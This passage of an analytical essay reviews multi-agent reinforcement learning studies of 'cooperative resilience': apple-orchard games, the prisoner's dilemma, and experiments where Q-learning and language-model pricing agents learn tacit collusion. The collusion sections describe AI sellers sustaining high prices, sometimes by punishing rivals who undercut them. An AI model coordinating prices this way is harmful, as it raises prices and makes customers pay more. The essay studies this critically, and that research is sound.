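*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that not every problem fits this rule. Suppose two apples are left on a tree and each agent can reach one. Picking is good for the team if only one agent does it, but disastrous if both do. Whether an agent's picking should raise or lower the team's estimate therefore depends on what the other agent does, so QMIX cannot represent all the values correctly.

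QMIX also had trouble learning the game. With a reward of 1 per apple, its agents drifted towards areas without apples, so the researchers had to raise the reward to 10.

The hybrid agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of the 500 test episodes, significantly less often than any of the three comparison groups. They also ate significantly more apples in total than each of those groups, and their episodes lasted significantly longer. Their resilience score was significantly higher than that of the random and ordinary agents, but not significantly different from that of QMIX.

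Maps of where the agents spent their time suggest how the hybrid agents managed this. The two ordinary agents crowded into one corner and competed for the same apples. The QMIX agents gathered in the opposite corner. One hybrid agent ranged widely, while the other stayed near the right-hand edge and moved little as it harvested.

QMIX agents ate less than the hybrid agents, ran out of apples sooner and took the last apple more often, yet their scores were not clearly different. With 500 episodes, a lack of data probably doesn't explain this. If the score compared each pair with its own undisturbed runs, QMIX may have scored well because its ordinary harvest was also poor.

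Sharmin and colleagues found a clear case of this in their freight network, which had 15 hubs. Their resilience index divides the volume of freight delivered after a hurricane by the same policy's normal volume. They compared a learned policy with two hand-written rules over 30 episodes:

| | Learned policy | Simple rule | More elaborate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience index | 1.044 | 1.043 | 1.053 |
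| Freight delivered | 262,090 | 232,636 | 250,266 |
| Average delay (steps) | 8.9 | 45.5 | 3.3 |

The learned policy delivered 12.7 per cent more freight than the simple rule, and the simple rule's delays were almost fourteen times as long as the elaborate rule's. The differences in the resilience index were not significant. Sharmin and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the index, which measures what it is meant to measure, but they recommend reporting absolute figures alongside it.

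### Four agents and three trees

The researchers then tried a larger orchard, a 16 × 16 grid with four agents and three trees. Regrowth stopped at sixteen apples in total, the equivalent of one full tree. They kept the configuration chosen in the small orchard but ranked 400 new runs of random agents to infer the reward. They tested the trained agents in 50 episodes of 2,000 steps, with apples vanishing at step 300.

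| | Hybrid | Ordinary training | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience score | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.274 |
| Apples eaten | 22.93 | 16.74 | 14.51 |
| Episode length (steps) | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Compared with ordinary training, the hybrid reward significantly increased consumption and episode length, but did not significantly increase resilience. Resilience scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.395 for the hybrid agents and 0.469 for the ordinary ones, so the 0.075 difference between the two methods is less than one standard error. If the true difference is that small, detecting it reliably would take roughly 500 episodes per method, so this test is weak evidence either way.

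Some episodes must have scored above 1, because scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.889 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.32, and the standard deviation here is larger. Lucky regrowth could produce scores above 1, and a few of them can hide a real difference between two methods.

The hybrid agents ate more apples than the ordinary ones because their orchard lasted longer. Both groups harvested at about the same rate. Dividing the average number of apples by the average episode length gives 1.19 apples per 100 steps for the hybrid agents and 1.15 for the ordinary ones. One would hope for this result from agents that have learned restraint, and it can be seen without a resilience score.

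### Is the evaluation circular?

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used the resilience score both to rank the example runs and to evaluate the trained agents. They argue that this is not directly circular because the agents never receive the score during training. The agents learn only from the inferred reward, which depends on the current state and not on the score of a whole run.

This answer is correct but incomplete. The agents could have scored badly, for instance if the inferred reward had been misleading, so a good score is evidence that the method can pass a preference for resilient runs on to new agents. But it is not evidence that the score measures cooperation, because training agents on any score's rankings would tend to raise that score. If standing in a corner had raised the score, for example, the same method might well have produced high-scoring agents that stood in corners.

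The evidence for the method has to come from other measurements, and these overlap more than they seem to. Eating the last apple in the small orchard ends the episode, so last-apple events and episode length largely measure the same thing. The winning configuration was also chosen partly for having few last-apple events and high reward. The resilience score includes consumption, so the two rise together partly because of how the score is defined.

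I still find the rise in consumption convincing. The ordinary agents were trained only to eat apples, yet they ate fewer than the hybrid agents. This comparison doesn't depend on a resilience score.

It is less clear that the resilience ranking produced this result. The inferred reward also differs from the ordinary one because both agents share it and it uses features that a person chose for their importance in this game. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues reply that the features alone do not automatically produce good policies, and that the method still has to learn suitable weights from the ranking. But other rankings might produce equally good weights. One could rank the same 500 runs by total apples eaten, infer a reward from that ranking, and train agents on it in the same way. If those agents performed equally well, ranking by resilience would have added nothing.

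PPO agents that share a reward for the group's total harvest would be another useful comparison. QMIX partly provides this comparison because it trains agents as a team, but its agents still harvested less than the hybrid agents, so it probably did not learn the game well. The hybrid agents were also the best of many versions. The ordinary agents should get as much tuning, because Li and colleagues found that better settings alone can raise resilience.

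The number of training runs matters too. Testing one trained pair in 500 episodes gives a precise estimate of how good that pair is, but estimating how often the method produces a good pair requires repeating the whole training with different random seeds.

### Seeing everything and knowing when the shock comes

Calculating the score requires information that may not be available outside a simulation: the full state of the orchard, undisturbed reference runs, and the time of each shock. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the full state and knowing when shocks occur are strong assumptions. They suggest estimating resilience from the agents' beliefs about the state, or detecting shocks from the data, but either would make the scores less certain and require more computation.

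These requirements apply mainly to training. Once the researchers have ranked the runs, nobody needs to tell the agents when a shock happens, because the inferred reward does not use the time of the shock. The reward does use the full state, since it counts every apple and measures both agents' distances, but an agent needs its reward only while it is learning. Agents in the orchard could therefore train with a reward calculated from the whole map and act on what they see around them. Sharmin and colleagues tried a related arrangement in one version of their freight system, where part of the training software saw all the hubs but each hub chose routes from its own limited observations.

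It is an open question whether the agents from the small orchard would still show restraint in the standard game. An agent there may see only part of a tree, so its view may not show that it is about to take the last apple. This is one of the main difficulties of the standard game, and the agents never faced it in the small orchard.

The need for full information is a bigger problem if the example runs come from the real world. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues hope to use records of human behaviour, which would provide examples of deliberate restraint that random agents don't. But there is no undisturbed copy of a fishing community to use as a reference.

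## Whether resilience reveals more about cooperation than total payoff

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is small enough to work out by hand where resilience and total payoff disagree. Suppose two players play 20 rounds. The payoffs are the ones that Jung and colleagues used: 3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a player who defects alone, while the other gets 0. In round 10, an experimenter forces one of the players to defect, once. Apart from that, both players follow the same one of four rules:

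- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move.
- Win-stay-lose-shift: cooperate in the first round, then repeat the last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and change it if it earned 0 or 1.
- Always cooperate.

The table gives the two players' joint payoff. The ratio is the pair's payoff from round 10 on divided by what the same pair would have earned in those rounds without the forced defection.

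| | Each of rounds 1–9 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Each of rounds 12–20 | Joint total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 109 | 0.83 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 115 | 0.92 |
| Always cooperate | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 119 | 0.98 |

The tit-for-tat players never recover. In round 11 the victim copies the defection while the defector copies the victim's earlier cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. With win-stay-lose-shift, the defector earned 5 and so defects again, while the victim earned 0 and switches to defection. Both earn 1 in round 11, so both switch, and they cooperate again from round 12.

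The ratio ranks the always-defect pair first because those players have no cooperation to lose, while the total correctly ranks it last. But totals of 109 and 115 don't show that one pair stopped cooperating for good and the other recovered in only two rounds. Measuring every pair against the same reference of 66 points, the payoff of full cooperation from round 10 onwards, would lower the always-defect ratio to 0.33, and the ratio would then rank the pairs in the same order as the total.

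Neither resilience nor total payoff shows whether a player gains by defecting. A player who cooperates to the end with a cooperating partner earns 33 points from round 10 onwards. Over the same rounds, the player forced to defect earns 35 if both players otherwise always cooperate, 33 if they use win-stay-lose-shift and 30 if they use tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat pair has the worst recovery of these cooperative pairs, and it is the only one in which the defector ends up worse off.

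### What a total leaves out

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) argue that counting the resources agents consume is not enough to understand a social dilemma, especially when outside events can harm the group. A total adds up payoffs over time and across players, so it omits when the group earned them and who received them. Groups A and B in the orchard had the same total even though one had destroyed its trees.

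Total payoff can also hide unequal shares. If the experimenter forces one member of the always-cooperate pair to defect in every round from 10 to 20, the joint total is 109, the same as for the tit-for-tat pair after a single forced defection. But the tit-for-tat players end with 57 and 52 points, while the always-cooperate players end with 82 and 27.

These are good reasons not to rely on total payoff, but they don't show that a shock or a resilience score is needed. Someone with the full record of payoffs could split it by player and by round.

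A shock can reveal differences between rules that don't show up in the full record of an undisturbed game. Without the forced defection, three of the four pairs cooperate in all 20 rounds and earn 120 points. Their rules differ only in how players respond to a defection. Since nobody defects, the three records are identical, and no analysis of them could tell the rules apart.

There is some evidence that the difference between resilience and payoff matters outside toy examples. In the taxi experiments of Shraga and colleagues, two groups with nearly equal payoffs kept different fractions of those payoffs after a change. Li and colleagues found that ordinary performance predicted resilience less well as disturbances became more damaging.

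### Sellers that return to high prices

Economists have used a forced defection to study pricing software. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices for competing products. The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 225 possible situations. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate.

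With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was about 1.93. The programs learned to charge prices between the two, which gave them about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. Sellers in this market cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other.

High prices could also result from poor learning. To test this, Calvano and colleagues let prices settle, then forced one program to undercut the other for one period. The other program cut its price in response, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that undercut lost money overall. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish defection and then resume cooperation. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports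 that the most successful Q-learning sellers in a simpler market learned win-stay-lose-shift, which produces the same sequence in the prisoner's dilemma.

Calvano and colleagues had two further arguments. After a small forced price cut, both programs first lowered their prices even further, which we would not expect if the system were just drifting back to its resting point. Programs without memory, which could not punish price cuts, made only modest extra profits.

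Later researchers confirmed the pattern but disputed its meaning. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed in *Artificial Collusion* that strategies with no reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same price path. Epivent and Lambin (2024) found in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that price wars also follow a price rise, which is odd for a cartel because a seller that raises its price loses customers to its rival.

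*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and switched off learning before the test. After a forced price cut, 98 per cent of pairs returned to their earlier pattern of prices. But in 914 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so these pairs would have returned after any disturbance.

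Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested untrained programs with random tables. These returned to their exact former prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained programs. Training also shortened the return from about 14 periods to about 5. But because untrained programs usually returned to their former prices too, the 99 per cent figure alone would overstate the effect of learning.

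The punishment was also a weak deterrent. The one-period cut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs, much as in 2020, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to each program's fixed policy, it raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, the gain was 10.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never discovered the profitable deviations.

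So the recovery of prices is well established, but it is poor evidence that the sellers were enforcing anything. A group can return to cooperation after a shock even if no member responded in a way that protects cooperation.

### Equal profits, different responses

Sellers can also enforce high prices even if those prices don't recover quickly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models to set prices in the same kind of market. Some trained against a rival that copied their last price, and others against a rival that undercut them in about half of the periods. Each trained model then played against a copy of itself.

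To test the pairs, they duplicated a running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period. Both versions used the same random draws, so almost any difference between them came from the cut. This gives a much cleaner reference curve than averaging separate runs, and the same method could remove much of the noise from random regrowth in the orchard.

The table compares the first training run of each kind. The gain is measured in units of one period's competitive profit.

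| | Trained against a copying rival | Trained against an undercutting rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit relative to competitive profit | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Share of the cut that the other seller follows | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain to the seller that cuts | +0.39 | −0.18 |

Prices and profits were nearly the same, but only the second pair made undercutting unprofitable. Tran and Yu conclude that a forced deviation can distinguish these cases when measures of outcomes cannot.

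A resilience score might still rank the two pairs the wrong way round. The pair that ignores the cut has no price war to recover from. In the pair that enforces, eight periods after the cut, the price was still down by about 77 per cent of the original cut. A score based on how well prices recover would favour the pair that anyone can exploit, just as the ratio favours always-cooperate over tit-for-tat. Detecting enforcement requires looking at how the other seller responds and whether the deviation is profitable.

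The difference between the pairs is less reliable than the table suggests. Only four of the nine models trained against the undercutting rival learned to enforce high prices, two of them narrowly, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the other seller matched them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices are also possible in theory without enforcement, deriving conditions under which Q-learning sellers choose the high price in every situation and never punish anyone.

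### Whose welfare?

Higher prices benefit sellers and harm their customers, and the demand model used in these experiments makes it possible to calculate by how much. Den Boer and colleagues list the profits at the two benchmark prices, and a standard formula for this kind of demand gives the benefit to customers.

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Joint profit of the two sellers | 0.446 | 0.675 |
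| Benefit to customers | 0.715 | 0.327 |
| Sum | 1.161 | 1.002 |

When prices rise from competitive to monopoly levels, the sellers gain 0.229 and their customers lose 0.388. Whether the same curve shows good or bad performance therefore depends on who is in the group. If the group is only the two sellers, a forced price cut is a shock and the return to high prices is a recovery. If the group also includes the customers, the price war is an improvement that ends when high prices return.

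*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the view that consumers suffer from high prices, not from the strategies behind them. This is true, but the strategies still affect what a regulator can do about the harm, because punishing a seller for enforcing a cartel will achieve little if nobody is enforcing one.

An arrangement can be resilient even when it is bad for all its members. Epivent and Lambin found that pricing programs sometimes settle on an outcome worse than ordinary competition and then penalise departures from it. Similarly, if the experimenter forced one member of the always-defect pair to cooperate in round 10, both would defect again in round 11.

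The same question arises in the orchard. In the 2025 comparison of people and language models, equality was slightly lower in groups that could talk, possibly because they kept the greedy bot away from the apples. Whether that counts against them depends on whether the bot is a member of the group or part of the shock. A resilience score needs an answer before the experiment starts. (Collective payoff needs one too, since somebody has to decide whose rewards to add up.)

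### Does payoff already include the cost of shocks?

A critic could accept that shocks matter and still see no need for a resilience score. Let $U$ be a group's payoff in an ordinary episode, $\rho$ the fraction it keeps in an episode with a shock, and $q$ the share of episodes in which a shock happens. The expected payoff is

$$(1-q)\,U + q\,\rho\,U = U\,[1 - q\,(1-\rho)]$$

Total payoff already includes the losses from shocks. For example, Group L might ordinarily earn 120 but only 60 after a shock, while Group M ordinarily earns 100 and still earns 90 after one.

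| Share of episodes with a shock | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff of Group L | 114 | 96 | 78 |
| Expected payoff of Group M | 99 | 96 | 93 |

Group M is the better choice if shocks happen in more than 40 per cent of episodes, and Group L if they are rarer. Once someone has calculated the expected payoffs, M's greater resilience is no additional reason to choose it. People who are especially afraid of a collapse can give bad outcomes extra weight, but they would still be comparing payoffs.

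Results from the larger orchard in the 2026 training study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues support the critic. Every test episode contained a shock, and the hybrid agents differed more clearly from the ordinarily trained ones in the number of apples eaten than in the resilience score.

The best reply is that $q$ is usually unknown and may change. Anyone who knows $U$ and $\rho$ separately can work out the expected payoff for any $q$, but the average alone applies only to the mix of shocks in the original test. Rare shocks may not appear in the test at all. If one episode in a thousand contains a shock, there is a 61 per cent chance that 500 episodes will contain none.

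This is a convincing argument for causing shocks on purpose and reporting the results separately. But researchers can do that by measuring only payoff, with and without a shock, so the argument does not show that they also need to track apples, trees and equality. *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI* (Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work by Shraga and colleagues, even treats a group's total reward as an indication of how much its members collaborate.

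### The indicators or the recovery?

The cooperative-resilience score differs from collective payoff in two ways. It uses several welfare indicators, and it compares performance after a shock with a reference. If it reveals something about cooperation that payoff misses, either difference could be responsible. Four measures would separate them:

| | Average over an undisturbed episode | Comparison after a shock |
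|---|---|---|
| Payoff alone | Ordinary payoff per step | Resilience score calculated from payoff per step |
| Apples, trees, equality and satiation | Average of each indicator | Cooperative-resilience score |

If the two measures in the bottom row are equally informative about cooperation, resilience's advantage over total payoff comes from its indicators, and measuring recovery adds nothing. If the two in the right-hand column are equally informative, payoff alone is enough once a shock is included. The payoff-only score should use the apples eaten at each step, because a running total can never fall, even after a shock.

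None of the studies by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues makes this comparison, but their results suggest that much of what resilience reveals comes from the indicators themselves. In the 2025 study, the average numbers of apples and trees left in the orchard were enough to distinguish people from GPT-4 agents. Counting trees can also reveal that an undisturbed group is stripping them long before its harvest drops.

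The prisoner's dilemma supports the opposite view. Payoff is its only indicator, yet the shock distinguishes tit-for-tat from win-stay-lose-shift. Whether indicators or recovery are more informative probably depends on the game. Measuring a resource is enough to show that it is slowly running out, but if cooperation rests on how players would react to a cheat, the difference between strategies appears only after someone cheats.

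### Recovery without cooperation

A shared resource can grow back even if nobody changes their behaviour. In the fishery of Piatti and colleagues, the fish left after each monthly harvest double, up to a limit of 100 units. Suppose the agents always catch 40 units in total. If a shock leaves $S$ units, next month's stock is $2(S-40)$, which is more than $S$ only if $S$ is above 80.

If the shock leaves 90 units, the stock is back at 100 after one month even if the agents ignore the shock. If it leaves 70 and they ignore it, the stock falls to 60, then to 40, and the third harvest removes the last fish. To recover from 70, the agents would have to catch less than 35. Recovery from the smaller shock is therefore not evidence of how the agents respond to trouble, because only the larger shock requires them to reduce their catch.

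It is fair to credit the agents for catching only 40 fish if they keep a margin on purpose. If they caught 50, the stock would stay at 100 in normal times, but the loss of even one fish would start a collapse. The smaller catch is then a form of preparation, which the definition of cooperative resilience includes. But the agents might also catch 40 because they are bad at fishing, as the untrained apple pickers of 2017 were bad at finding apples.

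To isolate the agents' response to a shock, a simulation could ignore their policies after the shock and replay the moves they made in the undisturbed run. If the orchard or fishery still recovered just as well, their response contributed nothing. Like the random pricing programs, the replay gives a baseline for how much recovery to expect from the system alone.

Groups with no reason to cooperate are another useful control. The ordinarily trained agents in the larger orchard learned only from the apples they ate themselves, and in half of the episodes they ate the last apple in the whole orchard. Yet their resilience scores were not significantly lower than those of the hybrid agents. Agents that moved at random scored much lower, but this mainly shows that the score can detect a ruined orchard. Distinguishing cooperative groups from competent selfish ones is harder, and the evidence that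 the score can do this is weak.

### Surviving a bad partner

An experiment with language models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a group can withstand a shock for reasons that have little to do with cooperation. Six players try to prevent a shared disaster. Each starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, everyone loses everything with probability $p$.

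An equal split is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. The group as a whole does best by reaching the target exactly if $p$ is above one half, and by paying nothing if $p$ is below one half. In an earlier experiment with people, groups reached the target half of the time when $p$ was 0.9 and never when it was 0.1.

The language models adjusted much less to the risk. In groups of six copies, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid when $p$ was zero, including Grok 4.20, which paid 37 of its 40 units. At zero risk there was no disaster to prevent, so the payments helped nobody. When Huynh and colleagues stated that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude and Gemini paid almost nothing at zero risk, but they still paid an equal share when $p$ was 0.1.

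Huynh and colleagues then put different models in the same group. Qwen usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, even if the group needs its contribution. Groups of six Gemini players had always reached the target, but with one Qwen player in the group they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok players coped with having a Qwen player.

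Simple arithmetic explains most of this. The middle row of the next table is for the case where the other five players pay their usual average and Qwen pays 18.

| | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment per player | 20.0 | 20.9 | 35.1 |
| Pool with five such players and one Qwen | 118.0 | 122.5 | 193.5 |
| Average payoff with six copies, all risk levels | 20.0 | 18.9 | 5.0 |

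The Gemini groups fail because they pay exactly what is needed and the pool ends up 2 units short. Claude's small surplus covers the gap. Grok's surplus is very large, partly because it keeps paying after the pool has reached the target. When it played with five scripted partners who always paid 4, Grok paid another 16 units per game after that point.

The Gemini groups have the highest total payoff and the Grok groups the lowest, but the Gemini groups are the worst at absorbing a bad partner. So the shock reveals that the Gemini groups have no margin for error, which total payoff doesn't show. But it would be strange to conclude that Grok's players are more cooperative, since the Gemini players made their payments reliably and the newcomer let the group down.

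Grok players also paid too much for their protection. If the Gemini groups' success rate of 11 in 30 applied at a disaster risk of 0.9, each Gemini player would still keep about 8.6 units on average with the unreliable partner present. A Grok player who pays 35 units keeps only 5, even if the disaster never happens.

Individual payoffs can mislead in the other direction. Within any group, the player who contributes least earns most. When Huynh and colleagues simulated a population of six players who copied higher earners, Qwen became the most common model. At a risk of 0.9, groups selected by this copying reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent when the model was chosen at random.

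### An independent measure of cooperation

Showing that resilience reveals more about cooperation than payoff does requires a separate measure of how cooperative a group is. The main texts of the three studies by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues do not test the resilience score against such a measure. The closest is the 2026 study's count of how often agents eat the last apple, used as a sign of selfishness. Across the three kinds of agents in the larger orchard, higher scores went with fewer last apples eaten. But three averages are very little evidence, and running out of apples both lowers the score and makes the agents look less restrained.

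One could argue that this test is unnecessary because the score measures how well a group maintains its welfare, and the group's welfare is what matters. That is a reasonable defence of the score as a measure of resilience, but it means dropping the stronger claim that a high score is a sign of cooperation.

To check their test, Tran and Yu instructed a language model to keep prices high and punish any price cut, then confirmed that the test detected the punishment. Researchers could check the resilience score in a similar way by scripting the players in the orchard. Some groups would leave the last apple on every tree, some would also drive away anyone who took it, and some would pick whatever they could reach. The researchers could adjust how fast the players move so that all the groups earn the same collective payoff in episodes without shocks. If the resilience score then separated the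 restrained groups from the greedy ones better than payoff measured after the same shocks did, it would have revealed something about cooperation that payoff did not.

The set should also include groups that hardly pick anything, because the over-cautious agents in the 2026 study got high scores that way. Such players never take the last apple, so counting how often players take it would make them look cooperative too. A better measure would count only the times a player who is otherwise picking apples reaches the last one and leaves it. That player gives up an apple it would normally have eaten, and the whole group benefits when the tree grows back.
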